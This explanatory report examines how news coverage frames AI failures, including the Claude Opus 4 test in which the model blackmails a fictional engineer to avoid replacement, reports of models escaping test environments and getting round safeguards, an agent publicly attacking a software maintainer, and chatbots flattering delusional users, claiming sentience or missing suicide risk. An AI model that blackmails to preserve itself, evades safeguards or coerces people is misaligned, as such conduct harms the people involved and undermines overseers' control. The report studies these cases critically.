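Some recent stories describe the model itself as getting round the safeguards. *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. The article quotes a researcher, Jacqui Muller, who asked how a model with guardrails against such behaviour "was able to circumvent them". It later explains that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some of those guardrails for the test. Readers who stopped before this explanation would blame the model and miss a good reason to blame OpenAI. Muller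 added that a company that removes safeguards for a test is still responsible for containing it.

In October, Stan (2026) likewise wrote in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Claude models "dodged web limits" during tests. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for its internal tests, which suggests that the set-up was a large part of the problem. Neither Mawson nor Stan uses the word "jailbreak", but both use similar language about limits and evasion, which draws attention to whoever got past the barrier rather than whoever built it.

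Reporters can often check whether a harmful answer required a jailbreak by seeing if the model gives the same answer to a plain request. The difference also matters in court, where a company may argue that the user circumvented its safeguards.

### Blackmail in a test and in the headlines

The system card for Claude Opus 4 also described the test that made "blackmail" a word for an AI failure. Anthropic told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The designers let the model choose only between accepting replacement and threatening the engineer.

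Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when emails described its replacement as sharing its values, and more often when the replacement seemed to have different values. Earlier models also attempted blackmail, but less often. Anthropic also found that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic called such extreme actions rare and difficult to elicit in the final model, and concluded that they were not a major new risk.

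The figure of 84% applies only to this scenario. A rate for ordinary use would be roughly

chance of blackmail = chance that such a situation arises × chance of blackmail in that situation

and the test measured only the last term. If one task in a million resembled the scenario closely, and nothing else led to blackmail, the rate in use would be below one in a million. Nobody knows the true frequency, and it would presumably rise as companies give models more access to email.

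The headlines mostly described the blackmail as an ordinary event. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* and Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* both make it sound like a habit. Nolan's headline described the model threatening to reveal an engineer's affair, although neither the engineer nor the affair existed. Shibu's (2025) headline, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, extended the result to the reader. The subheading directly beneath it gave the 84% figure and its condition, a choice between blackmail and deactivation. Editors often write headlines, so the reporters may not be responsible for any of these.

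Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) changed the meaning in another way, by describing a tendency as an ability. Any model that can write an email can write a threatening one. The test measured the model's tendency to do so under pressure, which is a more interesting finding than the ability.

Most of what the headlines left out was in the articles. The BBC explained the fictional company, the choice between two options and the preference for ethical methods. Nolan's summary calls the experiment a "fictional test", and Fox Business described the emails as fabricated, though only after an opening line about a model that "isn't afraid" to blackmail developers. IBTimes UK included the word "test" in its headline, *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*, but that word does not tell readers that the designers had blocked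 every alternative, which is probably the most important omission. In June, Fortune (2025) called the experiment "highly engineered" and explained the two options when it reported on similar tests of other companies' models.

The Next Web (2026) argued a year later that it hardly matters to Kyle, who received the threat, whether the model wanted to survive or was reproducing a pattern from its training text, since the message is the same. This is right about risk and offers some defence of the headlines, because a business that connects a model to its email should care what the model will send, whatever the cause. But Kyle was a character in the test, and reporters could have conveyed the risk without implying that the model had threatened anyone real.

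Later research has explained some of the behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that the safety training of that generation of Claude models consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no practice in using tools such as email. They think that in the unfamiliar setting the model fell back on its pretraining and continued the prompt as if it were a dramatic story about an AI. In a related sabotage test, for example, another Claude model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

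Here too, the blame shifted in news coverage. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) accurately described the blackmail as part of a "theoretical testing scenario", but its headline presents science fiction as the cause. Kutasov and colleagues do regard such stories as a likely source of the behaviour, though they attribute the failure largely to gaps in Anthropic's safety training. Ars Technica may not be at fault, since it quotes Anthropic's own phrase about internet text that "portrays AI as evil".

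By May 2026, according to The Next Web, every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on this evaluation. Readers need as much context for that score as for the 84%, because a model can learn to pass a well-known test without becoming much safer elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios built like the test, but still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

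Lynch and colleagues then looked for new failures in models from six companies. Besides the fraud, they found a model that secretly altered an experiment it objected to. They state that these were simulations and that they had deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour. They also mention a real incident. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack is closer to the everyday meaning of coercion than anything in the system card.

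News stories can mix real incidents with experiments. Mawson opened by describing AI that escapes test environments "to hack companies or blackmail people". The hack of Hugging Face was real, but the blackmail took place in Anthropic's 2025 experiments. Later in the story, Mawson quotes Anthropic's statement that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

"It was only a test" has meanwhile become less reassuring. The false tip described in Stan's article went to a real police department, in Philadelphia, while Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, though officials processed none of them and Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. The headline on Stan's article ends with "during testing", but the social media version omits those words. In 2025, leaving out the test made a fictional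 event look real. Here the shorter headline is arguably better, because "during testing" might suggest that nothing reached anyone outside the laboratory.

### Experiments on the choice of words

In the experiments that come closest to testing the effect of a failure's name, researchers varied the name of the system, its description, or the failure itself. They did not show two groups of readers the same failure under different names, such as "hallucination" and "error", and compare how much each group trusted the product or whom it blamed.

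What an automated system is called seems to affect somewhat how people judge it. Tech Monitor reported on an experiment in which people judged the same kind of automated decision under different labels. They rated "artificial intelligence" as less trustworthy and less fair than the alternatives, and "statistical model" as the most trustworthy and the fairest. The researchers added that the system's task had a larger effect than its name.

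Describing AI in humanlike language has produced weaker results. Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, randomly assigned 954 people to descriptions of fictitious AI systems in humanlike or neutral language. The humanlike wording did not increase trust overall, and the type of product appeared to matter more. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites this study and one other that found no overall effect, and notes that the effect may depend on the technology, the wording and what researchers measure. The descriptions were of products that work, so the results show little about the effect of stories about products that fail.

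In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched either one of three short videos about language models or no video. Presenting the models as companions changed which mental capacities viewers attributed to them. A headline about an AI's "self-preservation" might have a similar effect, but a headline exposes readers to much less than a video does.

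A second group of studies varies the failure. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, had people read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In their second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name and was either an AI or a human. Participants thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but did not think worse of humans in general when it was a human. If news stories work the same way, a report that Claude resorted to blackmail may harm the reputation of every company's chatbot. However, the study compared a bad act with a neutral one, so it cannot show what effect the word "blackmail" itself has.

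Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between chatbot apologies for a biased answer, a wrong reservation time and a citation to an article that did not exist. Participants considered the invented citation serious but showed no clear preference among the apologies for it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust after experiencing hallucinations, while 49% reported no change. Some lost trust during the survey, after reading an example. They were reacting to the failure, and might have reacted the same way if it had been called something else.

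The charge that "hallucination" excuses companies rests on what the word means, and there is no evidence yet about what readers conclude from it. Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by showing readers versions of an article about a false citation that differ only in that noun, then asking who should have prevented the mistake.

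## How separate failures were merged into "AI psychosis"

Unlike "hallucination", which refers to a model's output, "AI psychosis" refers to something that happens to a person. Because the term doesn't specify what the chatbot did, it can cover cases in which the chatbot made a false statement, flattered the user, played a romantic role or missed a cry for help.

In psychiatry, psychosis is a disturbed grasp of reality. Its main signs are disorganised thinking, hallucinations (here meaning perceptions of things that are not there) and delusions, which are beliefs that contrary evidence does not change.

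### From a hypothesis to a headline

The idea of "AI psychosis" came from a psychiatrist, though most of the publicity for the name came from the press. In a 2023 editorial, Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University in Denmark asked whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Dolan recalls in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025) that the warning sounded speculative at the time.

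Stories of actual cases reached a wide audience in spring 2025. *Rolling Stone* wrote in May about people losing loved ones to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies", and the *New York Times* followed in June. The technology site Futurism used "ChatGPT psychosis" in a headline on 28 June. *Psychology Today* used "AI psychosis" in a headline on 21 July, and within a month *Time*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC had done the same. Lehrer finds in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* that no single person or outlet gets credit for the term.

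Reporters noticed early that "AI psychosis" was a vague term. On 21 August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that people were using it for "a range of different incidents". In September *Wired* quoted James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies in London, who said that the reported cases were almost entirely about delusions and that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better name. Five days later O'Toole (2025) posted both terms to the American Dialect Society's mailing list as new vocabulary, in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*.

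Clinical reports came later. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman in *You're Not Crazy*, and believed her case was among the first from clinical practice. In December, Hudon and Stip (2025) adopted the press's term as a descriptive label in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*. With "hallucination", reporters had instead taken the term from researchers.

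By 2026 people were also using the term as a joke. Lehrer went to an "AI Psychosis Summit" on 30 April hoping to learn about the condition, and the first thing he saw was a lewd deepfake video. Some outlets had meanwhile begun using more precise language. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, updated in June, has "AI delusions" in its headline.

### What the name puts together

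*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) defines AI psychosis as delusional, paranoid and even suicidal spirals after long conversations with chatbots, which covers more than psychosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) lists the best-known cases given that name. In one, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed his belief that she was poisoning him. Two others are the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, and Adam Raine, aged 16. The paper's account of the two boys mentions no delusion.

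A delusion can also be about a chatbot. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous gives the example of someone developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Removing the chatbot would probably not stop the illness. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026) similarly distinguishes the belief that a phone is choosing posts to harass its owner from delusions that grow through dialogue with a chatbot.

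The term "AI psychosis" also covers emotional dependence and unusual beliefs, though neither is necessarily an illness. Nielsen and Osler mention users who grieve when an update changes their chatbot companion. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes "spiritual awakening" experiences that can be destabilising but doctors do not recognise as mental illness. Unusual beliefs are hard to separate from illness because, as the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* explains, people hold them with every degree of conviction.

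Torous complains that any case involving AI now gets the label, which drowns out the people whose psychosis a chatbot may really have triggered. He and two colleagues propose asking what part the chatbot played:

- a catalyst sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis;
- an amplifier worsens symptoms that already exist;
- a co-author develops a harmful story with the user over time, as a chatbot did with the young man who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen;
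- an object is what the delusion is about.

### The case against the name

Nielsen and Osler, who approach mental illness through philosophy, think the category is far too wide. They criticise a 2025 definition that covers any psychiatric symptoms that begin or worsen after intense or prolonged use of AI. Under this definition, a man with an anxiety disorder whose insomnia gets worse after late nights using a chatbot would have AI psychosis, even though his grasp of reality is sound and he knows he is unwell.

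Restricting the name to delusions about AI would not help much, in their view, because the subject of a delusion is a poor guide to the underlying illness. Someone convinced that the neighbours are spying may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and each may need different treatment. Delusions about machines are also not new. An 1810 account describes a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him.

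"AI-induced psychosis" is narrower, but "induced" implies a cause that nobody has established. Nielsen and Osler compare it to "job loss psychosis". Losing a job may well come before a breakdown, but so may a family history of illness or a month without proper sleep. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if people who are already becoming unwell seek out longer and more intense conversations with AI.

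They tentatively suggest that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, such widespread use should have produced many more cases. This argument is weak, because if chatbots caused psychosis in one user in 100,000, 800 million users would yield 8,000 cases, and many psychiatrists might never see one.

Their worry about stigma is more convincing. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot may not tell a doctor or a sister about it if people usually call such things psychosis. Nielsen and Osler still think chatbots can do harm, because constant affirmation may gradually change a person's sense of what is real, even if no delusion ever forms.

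### The case for a distinct category

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) made the opposing case three months later, in August. Au Yeung also led the 2025 paper whose definition Nielsen and Osler criticised. The new paper narrows that definition to psychotic symptoms and replaces "induced" with "associated".

Their best argument is that the user and the chatbot build the delusion together, which they consider new. Unlike a television that a viewer thinks is talking to him, a chatbot replies, and it does so in the user's own terms. The user builds on the reply, and after a few weeks the two have produced an elaborate belief. Au Yeung and colleagues also think the reported cases look unlike typical schizophrenia, because hallucinations are rare, thinking is seldom disorganised, and people who withdraw from their families seem to transfer their wish for company to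 the chatbot instead of losing it.

Another argument for an agreed category is that it would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, as they already ask about drugs. Researchers in different hospitals could count cases by the same definition, and regulators could log them as they log the side effects of medicines.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence is weak and does not recommend a new diagnosis. Its cases lean towards dramatic events, as news coverage does, and nobody has counted the heavy users who come to no harm. The authors synthesised the list of typical features themselves, basing some items on their clinical impressions rather than on reported cases. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the estimate does not show how many were already ill.

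Au Yeung and colleagues also suggest that people may begin to interpret their own experiences through a label they first met online. The label could then change the cases that doctors see, and later cases would appear to confirm the label.

### Clinical records from 2026

Doctors' impressions differ. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, counted a dozen hospital admissions in 2025 in which he thought AI had played a significant role. After reading the news, Torous, in Boston, expected a wave of such patients, but it never came. Published research did little to resolve the difference. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual.

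The most useful test so far appeared in October. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a Tennessee medical centre since December 2022. It found 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. Chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded use of a chatbot, and 17 had used one for something ordinary, such as finding recipes.

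This supports the complaint about over-inclusion, since counting every psychotic patient with a delusion about AI would have doubled the total. Bergson and colleagues also applied Torous's four roles to the 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their illness. The chatbot was an amplifier for 18, an object for six and a catalyst for three, and one case fitted no role. They found no co-authors, which is a problem for the theory of joint construction, though clinical notes may be a poor place to look for it because the evidence would be in the chat logs.

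Another result supports the idea of a distinct group. Of those 28 patients, 17 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users and eight of the 28 with delusions about AI alone. Early psychosis may therefore be a time of particular risk. Age doesn't fully explain the difference, because the ordinary users were almost as young. But doctors may search harder for a trigger when someone becomes psychotic for the first time. Also, 25 of those 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication, so few had been free of mental health problems.

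The 28 patients are 0.013% of the patients in the records. Bergson and colleagues think this figure agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but OpenAI counted weekly users and messages rather than patients, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Delusions were the main problem for only 11. Six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, five had eating disorders, and the rest had problems such as mania, compulsions or anxiety. The word "psychosis" would not fit most of this harm.

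The researchers stressed that their study did not prove causation, but others described it in stronger terms. Fortune (2026) reported that Østergaard warned that chatbots "are designed to target those most vulnerable", whereas the university quotes him as saying that they tend to validate what users believe. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health "and even suicides". The university's statement mentions suicidal thoughts but no suicides.

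The chatbot's effect is hard to isolate in individual cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The paper treats the chatbot as one factor among several, and drugs as the main cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a fever, after a week without sleep.

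### One conversation, five failures

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sycophancy and hallucination both act on a user's existing vulnerabilities. In an invented example of how these and other faults could combine, Owen is a night guard who sleeps badly. His chatbot stores notes about him and lets him give it a character.

1. In the first week Owen asks why the porch lights across the street flicker. The model tells him about a 1994 police programme that used porch lights to signal to informants. There was no such programme, so this is a hallucination.
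2. Owen writes that the neighbours must be signalling about him. The model praises his instincts and agrees. This is sycophancy.
3. He names the chatbot Mira and asks, in earnest, whether she is conscious and loves him. The model answers yes. It is keeping up a persona after the user has stopped treating it as fiction.
4. After two better days Owen starts a new conversation and asks only for help with sleeping. The model draws on a stored note that the neighbours are watching him, and recommends the back bedroom, away from the street. It has recalled the note accurately, but the system had saved his fear as a fact.
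5. In the fifth week Owen writes that everyone would be better off without him. The model, still as Mira, promises to stay with him always. It does not direct him to a crisis line or to anyone he knows, so it has failed to respond to a crisis.

Suppose a legislature bans "chatbot outputs that induce or worsen psychosis".

| Failure | Remedy | Would the ban catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| States a falsehood | Reward the model for admitting ignorance, and check its claims against sources | Probably not, since Owen had shown no sign of illness |
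| Agrees with a false belief | Penalise agreement in training, and test answers with and without the user's opinion | Yes, if someone can prove that Owen got worse because of it |
| Keeps up a persona | Drop the role when a user sincerely asks, and never claim to be conscious | Perhaps, if a court treats the romance as part of a delusion |
| Draws on stored memory | Record beliefs as the user's own, and let users inspect and delete them | Probably not, because advice to change bedrooms looks harmless by itself |
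| Fails to respond to a crisis | Detect the danger, drop the role and direct the user to human help | No, because despair is not psychosis and the fault is an omission |

The ban might also apply to a novelist's request for a convincing paranoid narrator. A broader rule against any psychological harm from heavy chatbot use could cover all five failures, but it would not identify which part of the product the company should repair. The phrase "delusional outputs", which American attorneys general used in December 2025, is similarly ambiguous because it could mean false statements or statements that reinforce a delusion.

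Chat logs suggest that these failures occur at very different rates. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, using software to label each kind of behaviour separately. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. A single score for "AI psychosis" would mostly measure sycophancy, so it could improve even while chatbots' responses to suicidal users got worse.

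Some remedies also have limits. In the logs, one user had the chatbot write a message that would restore its personality, then pasted it into new conversations, so deleting the stored memory would not have been enough to remove that personality. Crisis detection also makes mistakes. Human reviewers disagreed with the software on 12 of the 81 messages it had labelled as suicidal.

### Why families and officials use one name

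If Owen's sister found the log on his phone, she would see that her brother had talked to a chatbot for five weeks and become dangerously ill, rather than seeing five separate failures. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that Østergaard has been hearing from users, and especially from their relatives, since 2023. A single name helps such families find a doctor, a support group or one another. Officials are in a similar position, because the complaints they receive are about a breakdown or a death, not a memory setting. Nielsen and Osler object to the name but accept this political use of it.

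The failures can also make one another worse. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, a chatbot was much more likely to profess love and to claim or imply sentience soon after a user had expressed romantic interest. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that danger builds up over a conversation and rarely appears at a single point. If so, testing each failure with a single message would miss part of the harm. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, so how often the failures occur together is still unknown.

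A combined name is well justified for reporting harm, but much less so for writing rules. "Food poisoning" is enough to get a patient to a doctor, but the restaurant has to know whether the chicken or the water was to blame. Psychiatrists can start from the combined harm and then examine its parts. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, published in September 2026, has them ask separately about a patient's attachment to the chatbot, grasp of reality, risk of harm and ability to function.

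## Whether stories change the views of the public and legislators

A single name for chatbot harms may be convenient for a family or an official, but it affects policy only if legislators notice it. The best direct test of whether stories about AI get legislators' attention dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

### Emails to state legislators

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment in which two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. They pre-registered their hypotheses and methods before the experiment, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

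Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails combined three kinds of content with two themes, economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical effects. The three kinds of content were:

- a narrative, such as the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, or the growing rivalry between the United States and China;
- expert information, meaning neutral facts about AI with accompanying fact sheets;
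- basic background on the think tank with a link to its website, which served as the control.

The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on links to further material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and narratives raised it by 34%.

These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on the share of control offices that engaged. The abstract and the blog article do not give that rate. The table shows the gain for three assumed rates, assuming about 2,400 offices, a third of the total, received each kind of content.

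| Control offices engaging (assumed) | With expert information | With a narrative | Gain from a narrative | Extra offices engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 0.7 points | 16 |
| 10% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 3.4 points | 82 |
| 20% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 6.8 points | 163 |

If the true control rate was near the one in the table's top row, the 34% increase amounts to 16 offices. The table also shows why Schiff and Schiff treat narratives and expert information as equally effective, despite the gap between 34% and 28%. At a control rate of 10%, the two differ by 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the difference of about one point that chance alone would typically produce with groups of this size.

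Because the emails went out at random, their content almost certainly caused the extra engagement. This is much stronger evidence of cause than the order of events around a real law. But the control email linked to an organisation's website, while the others linked to a story or fact sheet, so some of the effect may be because people would rather read about a wrongful arrest than about a think tank.

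A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. It takes a second, an assistant may do it, and a legislator who opposes regulation has as much reason to read the material as one who supports it. Schiff and Schiff did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, sponsored a bill or voted differently. A think tank also sent the emails directly to legislators, who may overlook a newspaper story among everything else in the paper.

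Stories about AI failures had no special advantage either. Legislators engaged as much with the economic theme as with the ethical one, so a story about China could apparently do as well as one about a wrongful arrest. This was true across political parties. These results support the modest claim that a concrete story can get a legislator's attention about as well as a fact sheet. Stories may do better outside AI. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) reports on Penn State research into emails about substance use.

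Engagement with the emails was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. State legislators have dealt with many AI bills since 2021, so the same emails might have less effect now.

### Twitter, Congress and the *New York Times*

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) used messages that people had sent of their own accord. Daniel Schiff, one of the two researchers behind the email experiment, collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019. He used lists of keywords to mark which messages concerned innovation, ethics or international competition, and a message could count under more than one of these.

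He first compared the groups two at a time, week by week. Two growing series will look related even if neither affects the other, so he used ARIMA, a method that accounts for each series' own trend and momentum. The table shows how much the second group's messages rose in a week when the first group's rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of week-to-week variation. The usual threshold for ruling out chance is a p-value below 0.05.

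| Relationship tested | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public to Congress | 22.4% (p = 0.003) | 20.2% (p = 0.015) | 13.1% (p = 0.149) |
| *New York Times* to Congress | 13.1% (p = 0.024) | 18.0% (p = 0.012) | 13.6% (p = 0.079) |
| Congress to public | 2.4% (p = 0.002) | 1.7% (p = 0.042) | 2.8% (p = 0.161) |
| Congress to *New York Times* | 8.5% (p = 0.01) | 9.0% (p = 0.003) | 6.1% (p = 0.119) |

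These percentages are based on small numbers. The 22.4% increase is about 1.5 extra tweets a week from all of Congress, on a baseline of 6.66. The 1,477 tweets over three years give a higher average, about 9.4 a week, and the same increase would be about 16% of that.

The weekly comparison cannot show who spoke first within a week. For that Schiff used vector autoregression, which predicts each group's messages from the recent past of all the groups together. With two weeks of history, the equation for Congress looks like this:

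C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

Here C, P and N are the numbers of messages from Congress, the public and the *New York Times*, and t is the week. The b terms capture Congress's own habits, such as a busy fortnight that continues into the next week. If the p terms still improve the prediction, public tweets contain advance information about what Congress will discuss. The public and the newspaper have matching equations, so the model can detect influence in any direction.

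The individual coefficients are hard to interpret, so Schiff used the fitted equations to simulate how a sudden jump in one group's messages would affect the others. In the simulations, Congress tweeted more about AI after a jump in public tweets, but a jump in Congress's tweets had no clear effect on the public. Past public tweets accounted for roughly 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention. The newspaper's effect was smaller, and its margin of error included zero.

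Congress's attention followed the public's, both on AI in general and on AI as a source of innovation. Schiff found no significant effect for ethics, the category closest to most stories about AI failures, and concludes that policymakers may listen only when the public talks about economics.

This last conclusion is stronger than the data support. A rise in public tweets was associated with an estimated 0.46 extra congressional tweets a week on innovation and 0.26 on ethics. Judging by the p-values, each estimate has a margin of error of more than 0.35 in either direction, so the two effects could easily be the same. Congress sent only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, which is very little data. The newspaper's estimated effect on ethics tweets, 13.6%, is slightly larger than its effect on AI tweets overall. Schiff also says the public could have some influence on ethics.

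The share of Congress's AI tweets that touched on ethics rose from almost none to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. The share of *New York Times* AI articles that did so rose from about 70% to more than 90%. This is closer to the pattern in Congress, but it does not show whether the coverage led Congress or followed it. The levels for articles and tweets are not comparable, because long articles are far more likely to contain at least one keyword.

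One group's tweets can also predict the other's without causing them. A wrongful arrest, for instance, could set off public tweets one week and congressional tweets the next, with neither group influencing the other. Schiff acknowledges that his models leave out such focusing events, but argues that policymakers and the public probably learn most of what they know about AI from the media and each other, and that a hidden common cause should have produced more apparent influence in both directions. The second point answers the objection only in small part, because a common cause can look like one-way influence if one group reacts sooner. Twitter users who follow an event live will tend to react before a congressional office has approved a statement.

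The "public" here is also an unusual group, because people who add "#AI" to their tweets are probably more interested in the technology, and more likely to work with it, than most voters. Schiff suggests this explains why they talked so much about innovation. A parent whose child had been harmed by a chatbot might never use the hashtag.

### Experiments with readers

News can also influence legislators through voters. Most research on public attitudes cannot test this, because it records opinions without controlling what people have read. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys. Only 12.4%, or about 31, used survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different material and compare their answers.

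*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) describes an early experiment in which some Americans read a single sentence saying AI promised social progress, and others read one warning of dangers that could include the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% among people who read neither. Adding pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

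In an American experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 people read either a short definition of AI or the definition followed by a mock news article of some 400 words. One article described benefits for health, jobs, safety and education, and the other described risks in the same areas. On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article raised expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points and the worrying one lowered them by 0.80. The worrying article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points. The hopeful article had no significant effect on views of regulation.

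A flaw in that experiment may exaggerate its effects. The survey removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group saw only the definition and had no article to skip. The remaining readers were therefore probably more attentive than the comparison group. Comparing the two articles' readers with each other largely avoids this problem. Their expectations still differed by 1.2 points, so the articles clearly had an effect.

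*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found a similar pattern on the narrower subject of AI and the environment. In a pre-registered experiment, 2,142 Americans received either no text or a short text from a scientist or a journalist. The text stressed either AI's efficiency savings or its energy use. Participants then gave their views on scales from −100 to 100.

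The two experiments used different scales, so the table below gives each effect of the negative text as a share of the full range.

| Experiment | Expectations of AI's effects | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mock news article on AI's risks, May 2024 | down 13% of the scale | up 3.5% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, text on AI's energy use | down 15% of the scale | up 2.7% |

In both cases, expectations moved roughly four or five times as far as support for regulation. The second regulation result is also rather fragile. It was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.027), which looks for a change only in the predicted direction, but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

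Part of the explanation may be that many people already wanted regulation. The group that read nothing averaged about 42 on Brodeur and colleagues' scale, where 100 meant "very likely" to support stricter environmental rules for AI companies. Support could still have risen well above that, so this can't be the whole explanation. People may also have firmer views about government than about AI, and reading 400 words on data centres or chatbots is unlikely to change their views about government.

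People who read the negative text about energy use also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, and less inclined to use AI themselves. This resembles the spillover that Manoli and colleagues found after one AI assistant misbehaved. It made little difference whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist. Naming a news outlet as the source also made little difference, although a label on a survey page is a poor substitute for a newspaper that someone has read for years.

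*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a 2026 experiment, tested wording and content separately. Researchers recruited Americans between January and May and kept 815 responses from people who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages explaining either language models or recommendation systems, in humanlike or neutral terms. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or company deploying the system, and the AI itself by how responsible each was for various harms. In one example, a customer found a restaurant closed because its chatbot had given the wrong opening hours.

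The humanlike wording made little or no difference to readers' views, including how they ranked the developer. This is slight evidence against the worry that words like "hallucination" help companies escape blame, but it doesn't settle the matter because the texts did not report a failure. The researchers add that small effects could build up over years of reading such language.

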